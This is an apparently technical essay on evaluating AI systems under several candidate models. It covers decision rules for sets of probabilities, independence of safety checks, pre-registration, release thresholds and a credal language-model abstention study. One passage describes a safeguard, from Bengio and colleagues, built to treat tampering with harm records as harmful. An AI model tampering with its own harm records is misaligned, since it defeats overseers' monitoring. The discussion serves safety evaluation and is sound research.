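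When there are many models, the guarantee requires keeping even very improbable ones. With a million equally weighted candidates, a 95% guarantee needs α below 1 in 20 million. Bengio and colleagues tested their safeguard on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a payout is too high. With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses about the payouts, a 95% guarantee would need α below about 1 in 20,000. When α was close to 0, the safeguard rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but earned little. When α was close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and the machine often exploded. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a safeguard that used the model average.

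A small α also keeps models that the data can't distinguish. Bengio and colleagues compare a model of when harm occurs with a model of when the system records harm. The two make identical predictions until the recording fails, so data from before the failure can't show which is right. If α is small enough, both stay in the set, and the safeguard can treat tampering with the records as harmful before any tampering has happened.

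### When no candidate is true

All these guarantees depend on the true model having some prior weight. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls this assumption realizability. Without it, a Bayesian can still get limits on prediction errors, but the known proofs that an agent's actions are optimal no longer apply.

If no candidate model is true and observations are independent, the weight normally settles on the candidate closest to the truth by Kullback–Leibler divergence. That candidate may still be badly wrong about the claim that matters. For example, when two independent checks each missed 30% of faults, all the weight went to model 2.

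A guarantee holds approximately if some candidate gives every event a probability within a small distance d of its true probability. A bound that holds in every candidate is then wrong by at most d. With d = 0.01, a cap of 0.25 on double misses becomes 0.26. The same error matters more for rare failures, since it could double the 0.01 in model 1. If the checks are also independent in every candidate, the true probability of a double miss differs from the product of the true miss rates by at most 3d.

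Infra-Bayesianism deals with the problem by letting a hypothesis be a set of distributions. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to the theory, argues that an agent can't include an exact model of a world more complex than itself. It illustrates the danger with a learner who assumes that a coin has a fixed bias. The coin actually gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each run, the learner gives about 2/3 probability to the side that has just come up, but the next run is twice as long and contains only the other side.

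The introduction also describes a bettor, Bob, who gains $1.10 for a right answer to a yes-or-no question and loses $1 for a wrong one. Bob thinks each of two questions has an even chance of "yes". An opponent, Omega, who is good at predicting both Bob and the answers, chooses which question to ask. Bob would get both right only a quarter of the time. The other three quarters of the time, Omega can ask a question he would get wrong, so Bob loses about 48 cents a round on average. An infra-Bayesian bettor, Ingrid, uses a hypothesis that allows Omega to choose in any way. The worst case if she bets is a loss, so she declines.

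An ordinary Bayesian who suspected Omega of choosing questions this way could decline too, but Ingrid's hypothesis has the advantage of covering every way Omega might choose without having to list them. An evaluator could similarly adopt the hypothesis that each check misses at most half of faults, allowing the misses to overlap in any way and the rates to change over time. This covers models 1, 2 and 3 and the checks that miss 30%. It guarantees that the probability of a double miss is at most 0.5, but it doesn't guarantee that the checks are independent.

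A commenter questioned whether complexity is the obstacle, since two hypotheses can be too hard to compute in general but still give different, easily checked answers to one well-chosen question. A reply called such cases contrived and said that no practical set of hypotheses will contain an exact description of the universe. Both points apply to evaluation. One fault that only the reviewer catches refutes model 3, but that doesn't make either of the other models true.

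### One larger model

Statisticians often prefer to build one model that contains all the candidates. *Finite Mixtures*, a chapter in the guide to the statistical programming language Stan, recommends this when the candidates are similar. For example, an analyst considering one regression with only an intercept and another with only a slope should fit a single regression with both.

For the two checks, the larger model could have a miss rate for each check, a and b, and a covariance c:

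$$P(\text{both miss}) = ab + c$$

Models 1 and 2 both have c = 0 and equal miss rates, which are 0.1 in Model 1 and 0.5 in Model 2. Model 3 has a = b = 0.5 and c = 0.25. The larger model also includes a case the original set left out, in which the checks are independent and each misses 30% of faults. With data on 1,000 real faults from such checks, the evaluator could estimate c to within about 0.013 at 95% confidence.

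The drawback is that the larger model doesn't guarantee independence. Independence holds only if c is exactly 0, and a smooth prior over c gives that a probability of zero. The evaluator can report that c is small, or put some prior weight on exactly 0, which brings back a choice between two models. The larger model also has its own assumptions, such as constant miss rates.

In *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning*, Caprio, Dutta and colleagues (2023) consider a set of distributions to be better justified than a single hierarchical model, which puts priors on the uncertain parts of other priors. They let both the priors and the statistical models vary. But their sets include all mixtures, so the distributions no longer all keep the two checks independent. An evaluator who needs independence in every model should list separate models, and one who mainly needs good estimates should usually expand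 the model.

### Who chooses the set

A developer that evaluates its own AI system has a reason to leave out inconvenient models. Readers may not notice, because a report with the phrase "independent in every model considered" looks equally careful whether the developer rejected model 3 for a good reason or never thought of it. A critic, by contrast, has a reason to add far-fetched models.

Pre-registration limits both kinds of abuse. Before the evaluation, the developer publishes the candidate models, their prior weights and the admission rule, including the value of c, ε or α. The developer then can't drop a model because of an unwelcome result, or raise the cut-off until only favorable models remain. Bengio and colleagues' proof also requires the prior to be fixed before the data arrive. If the evaluator thinks of a new model later, the report can include it with a note of when it was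 added. Pre-registration can't fix a set that was too narrow from the start.

An outside reviewer can widen the set of candidates by proposing models the developer didn't consider. In Catalonia, an outside audit of the prison system's risk tool recommended replacing it with a more complex method. Singh and Castillo included that method in their comparison and found that a simple scoring system predicted about as well, with smaller gaps in error rates between groups.

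Reviewers could also examine the predictors that perform almost equally well, which developers already produce when they vary seeds and settings. Hsu and colleagues argue that regulators and auditors should be able to query and stress-test the whole Rashomon set. They also show that each additional predictor released can help an attacker reconstruct the training data, which is a reason to give reviewers the full set under confidentiality and publish only the claims that hold for every predictor in it.

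The admission rule should apply equally to the reviewer's models and the developer's. It can't settle every dispute, because someone can always invent a model that fits the existing data perfectly and breaks the guarantee. The reviewer should therefore give a reason to take a proposed model seriously, such as a known blind spot that the test suite and the human reviewer share. If the reason is good, the developer has to report that independence fails in that model or collect evidence against it. One real fault that only one check misses would be enough to rule out model 3, but ruling out a model in which the checks usually fail together would take many more such faults.

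## How can one decide from a report that covers several models?

Different actions can be best under different models in a report, so readers still need a way to decide once the set of models is settled. Kyburg and Pittarelli give an example with three acts, small enough to work through by hand under every common decision rule. Suppose a company must choose among three AI systems. The best choice depends on which kind of work will dominate next year, and two candidate models differ on that. The first three rows give the company's profit in millions of dollars.

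| | Mostly coding | Mostly customer support | Mostly translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁: buy the first AI system | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| a₂: buy the second | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| a₃: buy the third | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Probability in model 1 | 1/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 |
| Probability in model 2 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

In model 1, the expected profit from a₂ is 2.5 × 1/8 + 3.5 × 3/4 + 5 × 1/8, or about 3.563. The next table gives every act's expected profit and regret in each model. An act's regret is how far its expected profit falls short of the best act's in that model.

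| Act | Expected profit, model 1 | Expected profit, model 2 | Equal-weight average | Regret, model 1 | Regret, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 3.125 | 3.125 | 3.125 | 1.250 | 0 |
| a₂ | 3.563 | 2.938 | 3.250 | 0.813 | 0.188 |
| a₃ | 4.375 | 1.875 | 3.125 | 0 | 1.250 |

### Six rules, one table

An evaluator who averages the models with equal weights and maximizes expected profit chooses a₂, although it is the best act in neither model.

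Γ-maximin selects the act whose lowest expected value over the set of distributions, Γ, is highest. The minimum is over models, not outcomes. The lowest expected values are 3.125, 2.938 and 1.875, so the rule selects a₁.

Minimax regret picks the act whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regrets are 1.250, 0.813 and 1.250, so it picks a₂. Kyburg and Pittarelli discuss the statistician Leonard Savage's version of this rule for groups, which minimizes the largest loss any member faces.

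E-admissibility allows any act that is best under at least one distribution. When the set contains just the two models, it allows a₃, which is best in model 1, and a₁, which is best in model 2. If the set also includes all their mixtures, it allows a₂ as well, which is best whenever model 1 has a weight between 0.30 and about 0.57. E-admissibility can therefore give different results for a set and its convex hull, and Cozman finds it ironic that the rule came from Levi, the main advocate of taking the hull.

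Maximality rejects an act only if a single other act has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Each of the three acts beats each of the others in one of the two models, so maximality rejects none of them.

Interval dominance rejects an act if its highest expected value across the models is below another act's lowest. Act a₁ has the highest minimum, 3.125, and every act has an expected value at least that high in at least one model, so the rule rejects none of the three.

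| Rule | Acts it allows with the two models | Acts it allows with their hull |
|---|---|---|
| Expected profit under the equal-weight average | a₂ | a₂ |
| Γ-maximin | a₁ | a₁ |
| Minimax regret | a₂ | a₂ |
| E-admissibility | a₁, a₃ | a₁, a₂, a₃ |
| Maximality | a₁, a₂, a₃ | a₁, a₂, a₃ |
| Interval dominance | a₁, a₂, a₃ | a₁, a₂, a₃ |

Adding the mixtures changes the verdict only under E-admissibility. The other rules that use the whole set give the same verdict because their extreme cases are always at the original models.

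### How strict the rules are

Maximality and interval dominance give the same result in the three-act example. *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) includes an example where they give different results. A decision-maker must choose one of six gambles on a coin whose probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70.

| Gamble | Pays if heads | Pays if tails | Range of expected value | E-admissible? | Maximal? | Survives interval dominance? |
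|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | No | No | No |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | No | No | Yes |

The ranges for gambles 1 and 6 overlap almost completely, so interval dominance keeps both. But gamble 1 has the higher expected value at every permitted probability of heads, so maximality rejects gamble 6.

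Troffaes proves that this ordering holds in general. Every E-admissible act is maximal, because an act that is best under some distribution can't have an alternative that beats it under all of them. Every maximal act survives interval dominance, because an alternative whose lowest value exceeds an act's highest value beats it under every distribution. Γ-maximin always picks a maximal act, but not always an E-admissible one. Here it picks gamble 5, which isn't the best choice at any probability of heads. Minimax regret also picks a maximal act, because an act that is worse than the same alternative in every model has the larger regret in every model.

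Troffaes gives a strong argument against gamble 5, even though its safety makes it attractive. A lottery that picks gamble 2 with probability 0.2 and gamble 3 with probability 0.8 has an expected payoff of 2.40 whether the coin lands heads or tails, which is more than gamble 5's 2.35. No such lottery can beat an E-admissible act, and if lotteries are also available as options, maximality and E-admissibility agree for a convex set of distributions.

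The looser rules take less work. For n acts, interval dominance needs 2n bounds on expected values, while maximality needs n² − n. With 20 acts, that is 40 against 380. Troffaes therefore suggests interval dominance as a first filter. With a short list of models the difference hardly matters, because a table of expected values like the one above is enough to apply every rule.

Narrowing the set of distributions can only shrink the list of acts that E-admissibility, maximality or interval dominance allows. Γ-maximin usually picks a single act even when the decision-maker knows nothing, so a reader can't tell from the chosen act how much the evaluator knew.

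A more technical weakness appears when the set of distributions doesn't include its boundary, as when an evaluator thinks a failure rate is strictly below 5%. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show that comparing acts in pairs may then fail to identify which acts are best under some distribution in the set. This problem affects Γ-maximin and maximality but not E-admissibility.

### The case for the average

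Averaging the models' probabilities ranks every pair of acts. The company learns that a₂ is worth 0.125 more than either alternative, while E-admissibility leaves it two acts to choose from and maximality leaves it three. The averaged probabilities are also coherent. If the same act is best under every model, it is also best under the average, whatever the weights.

The ranking of two acts by their average doesn't depend on what else is for sale, but their ranking by minimax regret can. Suppose a fourth AI system comes on the market, with a profit of 6 if coding dominates and 0 otherwise. Its expected profit is 0.75 in model 1 and 4.5 in model 2. The largest regrets for the four acts are now 1.375, 1.563, 2.625 and 3.625, so the minimax regret choice changes from a₂ to a₁, even though the new system isn't chosen. The best act by the average is still a₂.

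Nehring (2009), however, argues in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* that someone who wants a robust choice has good reason to let it depend on the options available. Regret depends on what the company could have had, and the fourth system changes that. Still, a developer or supplier could exploit this dependence by adding an option nobody will choose.

Another reason to average is predictive accuracy, especially when the true model is in the set. *Comparing Bayes Model Averaging and Stacking* (Clarke, 2003) tests both methods on a set of three regression models, each with three explanatory variables that the others lack. Stacking chooses the models' weights by testing how well the weighted models predict data left out of the fitting. The table gives the average squared error in the estimated coefficients, from samples of 100 observations.

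| What generated the data | Bayesian averaging | Stacking | Most probable single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first model on the list | 0.03 | 0.043 | 0.03 |
| Variables from all three models | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Variables from two models, plus one from outside the list | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Two variables from the first model, plus two from outside the list | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Averaging never did worse than picking one model. It did better than stacking when the true model was on the list, but clearly worse when the true model was a blend of the listed ones. From a longer series of examples, Clarke concluded that stacking was usually more robust when the true model was not on the list.

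Later work gave both methods more theoretical support. Le and Clarke (2022), in *Model Averaging Is Asymptotically Better Than Model Selection For Prediction*, give conditions under which six kinds of average, including these two, predict at least as well as any model they include, with enough data. Zulj, Jin and Magnusson (2024), in *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators*, prove that when the set leaves out the true model, stacked linear regressions come as close to the truth, with enough data, as the best possible weighting of the same models.

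Stacking changes only the weights, though. Stacking the two models of the checks on an AI system still gives a mixture, and the checks are dependent in that mixture if both models get some weight.

Choosing a₂ is a sensible hedge because the company gets 0.438 more from it than from a₁ if model 1 is true, and only 0.188 less if model 2 is true.

### The case for an act that some model supports

Kyburg and Pittarelli object that a₂ is permissible only if the evaluator admits distributions that the evidence doesn't support. The company believes that either model 1 or model 2 is true. It should buy the third AI system if model 1 is true and the first if model 2 is true. If it buys the second, it already knows that this is not the best choice.

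Kyburg and Pittarelli cite Savage's group rule because it can pick a different act than averaging does, but the rule doesn't help their case here. If models 1 and 2 are the opinions of two group members, the rule picks a₂, which neither member prefers. In another of Kyburg and Pittarelli's examples, with the same payoffs, two members favor a₃ and a third favors a₂. An average that gives the third member three quarters of the weight picks a₂, while the group rule picks a₃. That is an argument against letting one member's weight decide the matter, but it doesn't show that compromises are irrational.

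The objection would also rule out buying moderate home insurance, which can be a reasonable choice. The homeowner knows that no insurance would be better if the house doesn't burn down, and that more cover would be better if it does. Moderate cover is therefore never the best choice in either case, so someone who had to choose an act that is best in some model could not buy it.

Troffaes's lottery test is a better way to tell a sound compromise from a poor one. Suppose the company buys the first AI system (a₁) with probability q and the third (a₃) otherwise. Its expected profit in model 1 is 4.375 − 1.25q, which is at least as good as a₂'s only if q is at most 0.65. In model 2 it is 1.875 + 1.25q, which is at least as good as a₂'s only if q is at least 0.85. No lottery over a₁ and a₃ can therefore match a₂ in both models, so a₂ passes the test that Gamble 5 fails.

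Lotteries weaken the minimax-regret case for a₂. A fair coin toss between a₁ and a₃ has an expected regret of 0.625 in each model, below the 0.813 for a₂. Choosing a₂ with probability two thirds and a₃ otherwise gives the lowest possible figure, about 0.54. Kyburg and Pittarelli set lotteries aside when they apply the group rule, and a company or regulator would probably do the same, since few organisations could defend making a major decision at random.

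The objection is most persuasive when nobody can justify the weights. With a weight of 0.2 on model 1, a₁ has the best average, and with 0.7, a₃ does. a₂ is best on average only if the weight on model 1 lies between 0.30 and 0.57, and an evaluator who recommends it on that basis should publish that range too. An evaluator who can't defend any weight can at least use E-admissibility to show that the evidence doesn't settle the choice. The company might then apply Γ-maximin to the remaining acts, which would select a₁.

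### A release decision with a risk threshold

Suppose a regulator allows an AI system's release only if the expected share of faults that reach users is at most 10%. The evaluator gives equal weight to the original two models of the checks, so the average probability that both checks miss a fault is 13%.

The rule concerns only an expected value, so the regulator needs only the average to decide, and rejects the AI system. A regulator who mistakenly multiplied the averaged miss rates would get 0.09 and approve it.

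If the report also gives each model's figure (0.01 and 0.25), readers can see how the decision depends on the weights. With weight w on model 1, the expected share is 0.25 − 0.24w, which is at most 0.10 when w is at least 0.625. A regulator who wants the limit to hold in every model must refuse release whatever the weights are, because the figure for model 2 exceeds the limit. Troffaes notes that E-admissibility and maximality always agree when there are only two options. Here they allow both options, because release is better in model 1 and refusal is better in model 2, so a regulator who uses either rule also needs a default.

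A cap on expected harm works this simply only if harm is proportional to the number of faults that escape. Suppose the developer can handle up to 200 escaped faults in the first 1,000 but must recall the product if there are more. The average for a single fault implies 130 expected escapes. With the two candidate models, the chance of a recall is about one half, because model 2 leads to about 250 escapes. If a single model with easy and hard faults is true, the expected number is still 130, but a recall is almost impossible. So the regulator needs the distribution over all 1,000 faults.

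Suppose the rule relies on two independent safeguards. The developer may measure each safeguard's miss rate on a separate batch of real faults, multiply the two rates, and release the AI system if the product is at most 10%.

| True model | Miss rate of each check | Product | Share of faults that reach users | Decision under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Release, correctly |
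| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Refuse, correctly |
| Easy and hard faults | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.13 | Release, wrongly |

The rule gives the right decision in both of the evaluator's models and fails in the third row. The average for the next fault is the same either way, so a regulator who has only that average can't know whether the rule is safe to use. The regulator needs a report that states whether independence holds in every model. Alternatively, the evaluator can run both checks on the same real faults and count the faults that both miss, so that no one has to assume independence.

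### Language models that withhold answers

One can also use interval dominance to decide whether an AI system should answer a question. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) tested this in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* with three small language models from 2024, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They fitted each model with five alternative adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, all trained on the same task. The adapters had different settings and were trained on different resamples of the examples, so they serve as the candidate models.

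Each adapter assigns a probability to every possible answer. The system gives an answer only if the lowest probability any adapter assigns to it is higher than the highest probability any adapter assigns to any other answer. That answer is then the most probable one under every adapter and every mixture of adapters. Otherwise, the system returns all the answers it can't rule out.

The rule sometimes withholds an answer even when the adapters agree. Suppose one adapter gives the leading answer 0.40 and its rival 0.30, while another gives them 0.55 and 0.42. The leading answer scores higher under both adapters, so maximality would let the system answer. This rule doesn't, because the leading answer's lowest score, 0.40, is below its rival's highest, 0.42.

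The first test used 500 questions from each of two multiple-choice science benchmarks. The last column gives the results of a method that averages the same five adapters, ranks the questions by how uncertain the average is, and answers as many as the interval rule did.

| Benchmark and language model | Questions answered | Accuracy on those | Accuracy of the averaged adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA, Llama | 83.0% | 97.1% | 95.9% |
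| OpenBookQA, Gemma | 86.4% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| OpenBookQA, Qwen | 90.6% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama | 73.4% | 90.5% | 88.8% |
| ARC-Challenge, Gemma | 88.2% | 93.4% | 92.7% |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen | 89.2% | 91.7% | 90.8% |

The system did not give a single answer on 9% to 27% of questions, and its lists averaged no more than 1.5 options. The advantage over averaging is small, at most 1.7 percentage points, or about six questions. The interval rule also sets its own cut-off, whereas someone who uses the average has to choose how much uncertainty is too much.

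The system was far more cautious on open-ended questions. Manchingal and colleagues grouped answers by meaning and ran 250 questions in each setting. The ranges cover the three language models.

| Setting | Questions answered | Accuracy on those | Accuracy if it had always given its best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, with the right passage | 31–48% | 91–96% | 74–78% |
| CoQA, with a corrupted passage | 4–8% | 22–33% | 12–14% |
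| TriviaQA, with the right passage | 1–6% | 94–100% | 76–86% |
| TriviaQA, no passage | 24–46% | 95–96% | 56–77% |

When the experimenters corrupted the passages that CoQA questions were about, the system nearly stopped answering, even though no one had adjusted a threshold. A cautious user would want this, but most of the few answers the system still gave were wrong.

On TriviaQA, the caution meant withholding many correct answers. Given the right passage, Llama answered only 3 of 250 questions, though its best answer would have been right on 86% of them. It answered far more with no passage. One reason was that the adapters formatted their answers differently. The method can't list every possible answer, so it adds the total probability of the unlisted ones to every rival's upper bound. With the passage, that probability averaged about 0.8, so hardly any answer could dominate.

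Manchingal and colleagues also derive a version for users who can state the cost of an error. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one −κ and no answer 0. If the lowest probability of the leading answer is p, its worst-case expected value is p − κ(1 − p). Γ-maximin therefore favors answering when

$$p \ge \frac{\kappa}{1+\kappa}$$

On CoQA with the right passages, Llama answered 54% of questions with 93% accuracy when κ was 0.5, and 16% with 100% accuracy when κ was 4. In every setting, the interval rule made the same decision as κ = 1 on at least 98% of questions. So although the interval rule has no threshold, in practice it treats an error as being as bad as a right answer is good. If an error is nine times as bad, the lowest probability would have to be at least 0.9 to justify answering.

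The results also depend on the set of adapters. Adding an adapter can widen the intervals but never narrow them. In a trial with Llama, the share of questions that the system could settle from the first word of the answer fell from 39% with two adapters to 27% with five. All five adapters share one underlying language model, so they can all repeat a mistake that the model learned before the adapters existed. The interval rule would then let the system give the wrong answer with confidence.

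## What does a report without a single probability cost its users?

The decision rules for several models deal with one choice at a time. But people who use a report often make several choices, learn more between them, and eventually want to judge how good the report was. These tasks are harder with a credal set, a range of bounds or a list of models without weights. A joint report includes weights, so it gives every event a single probability and avoids these difficulties for readers who accept the weights.

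### Two bets that guarantee a profit

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) describes two bets on a claim H, such as "model 2 is true". You know about both bets in advance. Someone offers you bet A and, right after you decide, bet B. You learn nothing about H in between. Suppose your probability for H is the whole range from 10% to 80%.

| Choice | Gain if H is true | Gain if H is false | Expected gain at 10% | Expected gain at 80% |
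|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A only | −$10 | $15 | $12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B only | $15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | $10 |
| Both | $5 | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Anyone with a single probability will take at least one bet, because A is favorable below 60% and B is favorable above 40%. With the range, each bet is good under some distributions and bad under others, so E-admissibility and maximality allow you to refuse A, then refuse B, and end up with nothing when you could have had a certain $5. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do this, and concludes that rational people have sharp probabilities.

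Elga considers several responses. You could bet as if your probability were the midpoint of the range, 45%, and take both bets, but then declining to name a number achieves little. Refusing A could narrow your range to 60–80%, which would make B attractive, but you would be changing your mind about H without learning anything about it. You could also refuse A and plan to accept B. Elga objects that B offers the same gains and losses whether or not you refused A, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two cases differently.

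In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga concedes that Γ-maximin, the rule that maximizes the lowest expected value, escapes his argument. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also argues that at least one rule for imprecise probabilities satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle. A bettor who follows Γ-maximin and thinks ahead would accept B after accepting A, because accepting both guarantees $5, while refusing B could mean an expected loss of $5. After refusing A, the bettor would refuse B too and end with nothing, because B alone could mean an expected loss of $7.50. The choice about A is therefore between $5 and $0. This reasoning works only if the bettor knows that B is coming. A bettor who expects only A will refuse it.

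Others see nothing wrong with a rule that permits refusing both of Elga's bets. Levi thought nobody was obliged to use the same distribution in two separate decisions. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they add that his argument would also show that no two goods are ever incommensurable, which seems to prove too much.

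The practical remedy for a report's users is to choose a plan for both bets at once. Accepting both is worth $5 more than refusing both under every distribution, so Γ-maximin, minimax regret, E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance all rule out refusing both. With a single probability, it makes no difference whether you choose a whole plan or one step at a time. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, accuse Elga of assuming that this is also true of sets of probabilities, when it isn't.

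A company is most likely to lose the $5 when two departments decide separately. Each turns down its deal because it might go badly. One person with authority over both deals would accept them.

### When a plan and an update disagree

A plan helps a company only if the company sticks to it. Suppose a company can pay either to make its AI system faster or to add a third check for faults. The table gives the value of each option in millions of dollars under the two models of the existing checks.

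| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Make the AI system faster | 10 | 1 |
| Add a third check | 2 | 10 |

Before choosing, the company will find out whether the test suite catches the next real fault, so it has four possible plans. The probability of a catch is 0.9 in model 1 and 0.5 in model 2.

| Plan | Expected value, model 1 | Expected value, model 2 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster system in either case | 10 | 1 | 1 |
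| Third check in either case | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Faster system after a catch, third check after a miss | 9.2 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Third check after a catch, faster system after a miss | 2.8 | 5.5 | 2.8 |

Under Γ-maximin, the third plan is best. Suppose the test suite catches the fault and the company updates each distribution separately. Both models stay in the set. The lowest value of a faster system is 1 and the lowest value of a third check is 2, so the third check is now best under Γ-maximin, contrary to the plan. It would also be best after a miss. The company therefore ends up with the second plan, whose lowest value is 2, compared with 5.5 for the third plan.

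Economists call this conflict dynamic inconsistency. It doesn't arise for someone who averages the models. With equal weights, a catch raises the probability of model 1 to 0.64 and a miss lowers it to 0.17. The best choice after either result is the one in the third plan.

Infra-Bayesianism, the theory of learning with credal sets, has an update rule that removes the conflict. For each model, the rule keeps the probability that the model gave to what happened. It also keeps the amount that the plan would have earned, on average, from the cases that didn't happen. After a catch, the sums for a faster system are:

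- Model 1: 0.9 × 10 from the catch, plus 0.1 × 2 from the miss that didn't happen, which makes 9.2.
- Model 2: 0.5 × 1 from the catch, plus 0.5 × 10 from the miss, which makes 5.5.

For a third check, the totals are 2 and 10. The lowest total is 5.5 for a faster system and 2 for a third check, so the company follows its plan. The full rule also rescales the totals, which doesn't change their order. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993.

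The drawback is that the company's choice after a catch depends on what it would have earned after a miss. Elga's complaint about plans applies here, since those earnings are no longer available. But a company that ignores them gives up a better guarantee when it plans, and a company that expects many such decisions should care about that guarantee. The company also needs to know how well each model predicted the evidence. A table with a row for each model can include this, but a range alone, such as 0.01 to 0.25, does not.

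### Evidence that widens the range

Learning something can also make a range wider. Toss a fair coin, and let A be the event that it lands heads. Let B be an event with an unknown probability q that is independent of A. Someone then tells you whether A and B agree, meaning that both happened or neither did. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(A \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{\tfrac12 q}{\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12(1-q)} = q, \qquad P(A \mid \text{disagree}) = 1-q$$

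If q could be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of heads widens from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1, whichever answer you get. This is an extreme case of dilation, the widening that also affected contaminated priors.

An evaluator could face the same situation with an untested grader. Suppose an AI system answers half of all questions correctly, and a new automated grader marks each answer as a pass or a fail. Let A be "the answer is correct" and B be "the grader's mark is correct". If the grader is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, A and B are independent. An answer passes when A and B are both true or both false.

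| Grader's accuracy | Probability that the answer is correct, before grading | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 80% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 60% to 90% | 50% | 60% to 90% | 10% to 40% |
| 40% to 90% | 50% | 40% to 90% | 10% to 60% |
| Completely unknown | 50% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |

Pedersen and Wheeler say that dilation occurs when the original range lies strictly inside the new one for every possible result. The last two rows meet this condition, but the second does not, because a pass moves the whole range up and a fail moves it down. In this example, dilation therefore occurs only if the grader might be either better or worse than chance, so that a pass is evidence for a correct answer under some distributions and against one under others.

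Pedersen and Wheeler argue that dilation depends on whether the coin is independent of the evidence, which is about agreement. Dilation seems paradoxical because the coin has nothing to do with B, but heads is independent of agreement only if q is exactly 1/2. If an event is independent of the evidence in every distribution in the set, its probability doesn't change in any of them, so the range can't widen. This is why a miss by the test suite left the reviewer's range at 0.1 to 0.5 when the set contained only the two models with independent checks.

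The philosopher Roger White objects that if you know your range will be 0 to 1 whatever you learn, it should be 0 to 1 already. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that each distribution in the set meets this requirement. For every q, a pass and a fail are equally likely, and the average of q and 1 − q is 1/2, so the probability before the result equals the expected probability after it. The range after a pass also represents different beliefs from the range after a fail, since high values of q make a correct answer likely after a pass and unlikely after a fail. The distributions are like committee members with different views about q who all start at 1/2, update correctly, and end up far apart.

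I find this defence convincing as an account of belief. An evaluator who knows nothing about a grader has no idea what its verdict means, and the wide range represents that correctly.

### Paying not to know

The effect on decisions is harder to accept. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, free information never lowers the expected utility of someone with a single probability. This can fail for someone with a set of probabilities. Suppose a bet on the AI system's answer wins $12 if the answer is correct and loses $10 if it isn't. Before grading, the bet's expected value is 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 10 = $1. After a verdict from the completely unknown grader, the lowest expected value is −$10, so someone using Γ-maximin refuses the bet. If they apply the rule one step at a time, they would pay up to $1 to avoid seeing the verdict. Elga mentions this weakness in his errata and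 credits Teddy Seidenfeld with first showing it.

At worst, a developer might use this reasoning to justify not looking at an audit. One better response is to plan ahead, since planning to take the bet regardless of the verdict is worth $1 for every q. A plan can always ignore information, so having the information can't make the best plan worse. But the developer then has to stick to the bet even if it looks terrible under some distributions once the verdict is in. Infra-Bayesian updating addresses this difficulty.

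It may be easier to test the grader on answers that people have already marked. If the grader's accuracy is between 60% and 90%, the developer can take the bet after a pass, when the bet is worth at least $3.20, and refuse it after a fail. Half of all verdicts are passes, so the verdict is now worth having, because this plan is worth at least $1.60.

Another proposal is to ignore evidence that would widen the range. According to Pedersen and Wheeler, Henry Kyburg's theory avoids this widening, called dilation, by always choosing the most precise estimate available, but this conflicts with updating by Bayes' theorem. Ignoring such evidence would also be a strange policy for an evaluator, because a verdict that widens the range can show how little anyone knows about the grader.

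If the evaluator allows every weight from 0 to 1 on model 1, the range also stays at 0 to 1 whatever the results are, because a weight of 0 or 1 never changes. The encyclopedia calls this belief inertia. A slightly narrower range, such as 0.01 to 0.99, fixes the problem. Three double misses in a row then lower the highest weight on model 1 from 0.99 to less than 0.01.

### Why ranges are hard to score

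Forecasters improve when someone compares their forecasts with what happens. The usual tool is a scoring rule, which gives each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a forecaster whose real probability is r, the expected penalty is

$$r(1-p)^2 + (1-r)p^2 = r(1-r) + (p-r)^2$$

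This is lowest when p equals r, so honesty is the only best policy. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

Some questions about a distribution have no such score. Suppose t is the true answer under two distributions, and a score makes t the best report under both. The expected penalty under a mixture of the two is the weighted average of the expected penalties under each, so t is also the best report under the mixture. For honesty to be the only best policy, t must also be the true answer under the mixture. A score can therefore elicit a property only if the distributions that share any given value of it form a convex set. Variance fails this test because a mixture of two distributions with zero variance can have positive variance.

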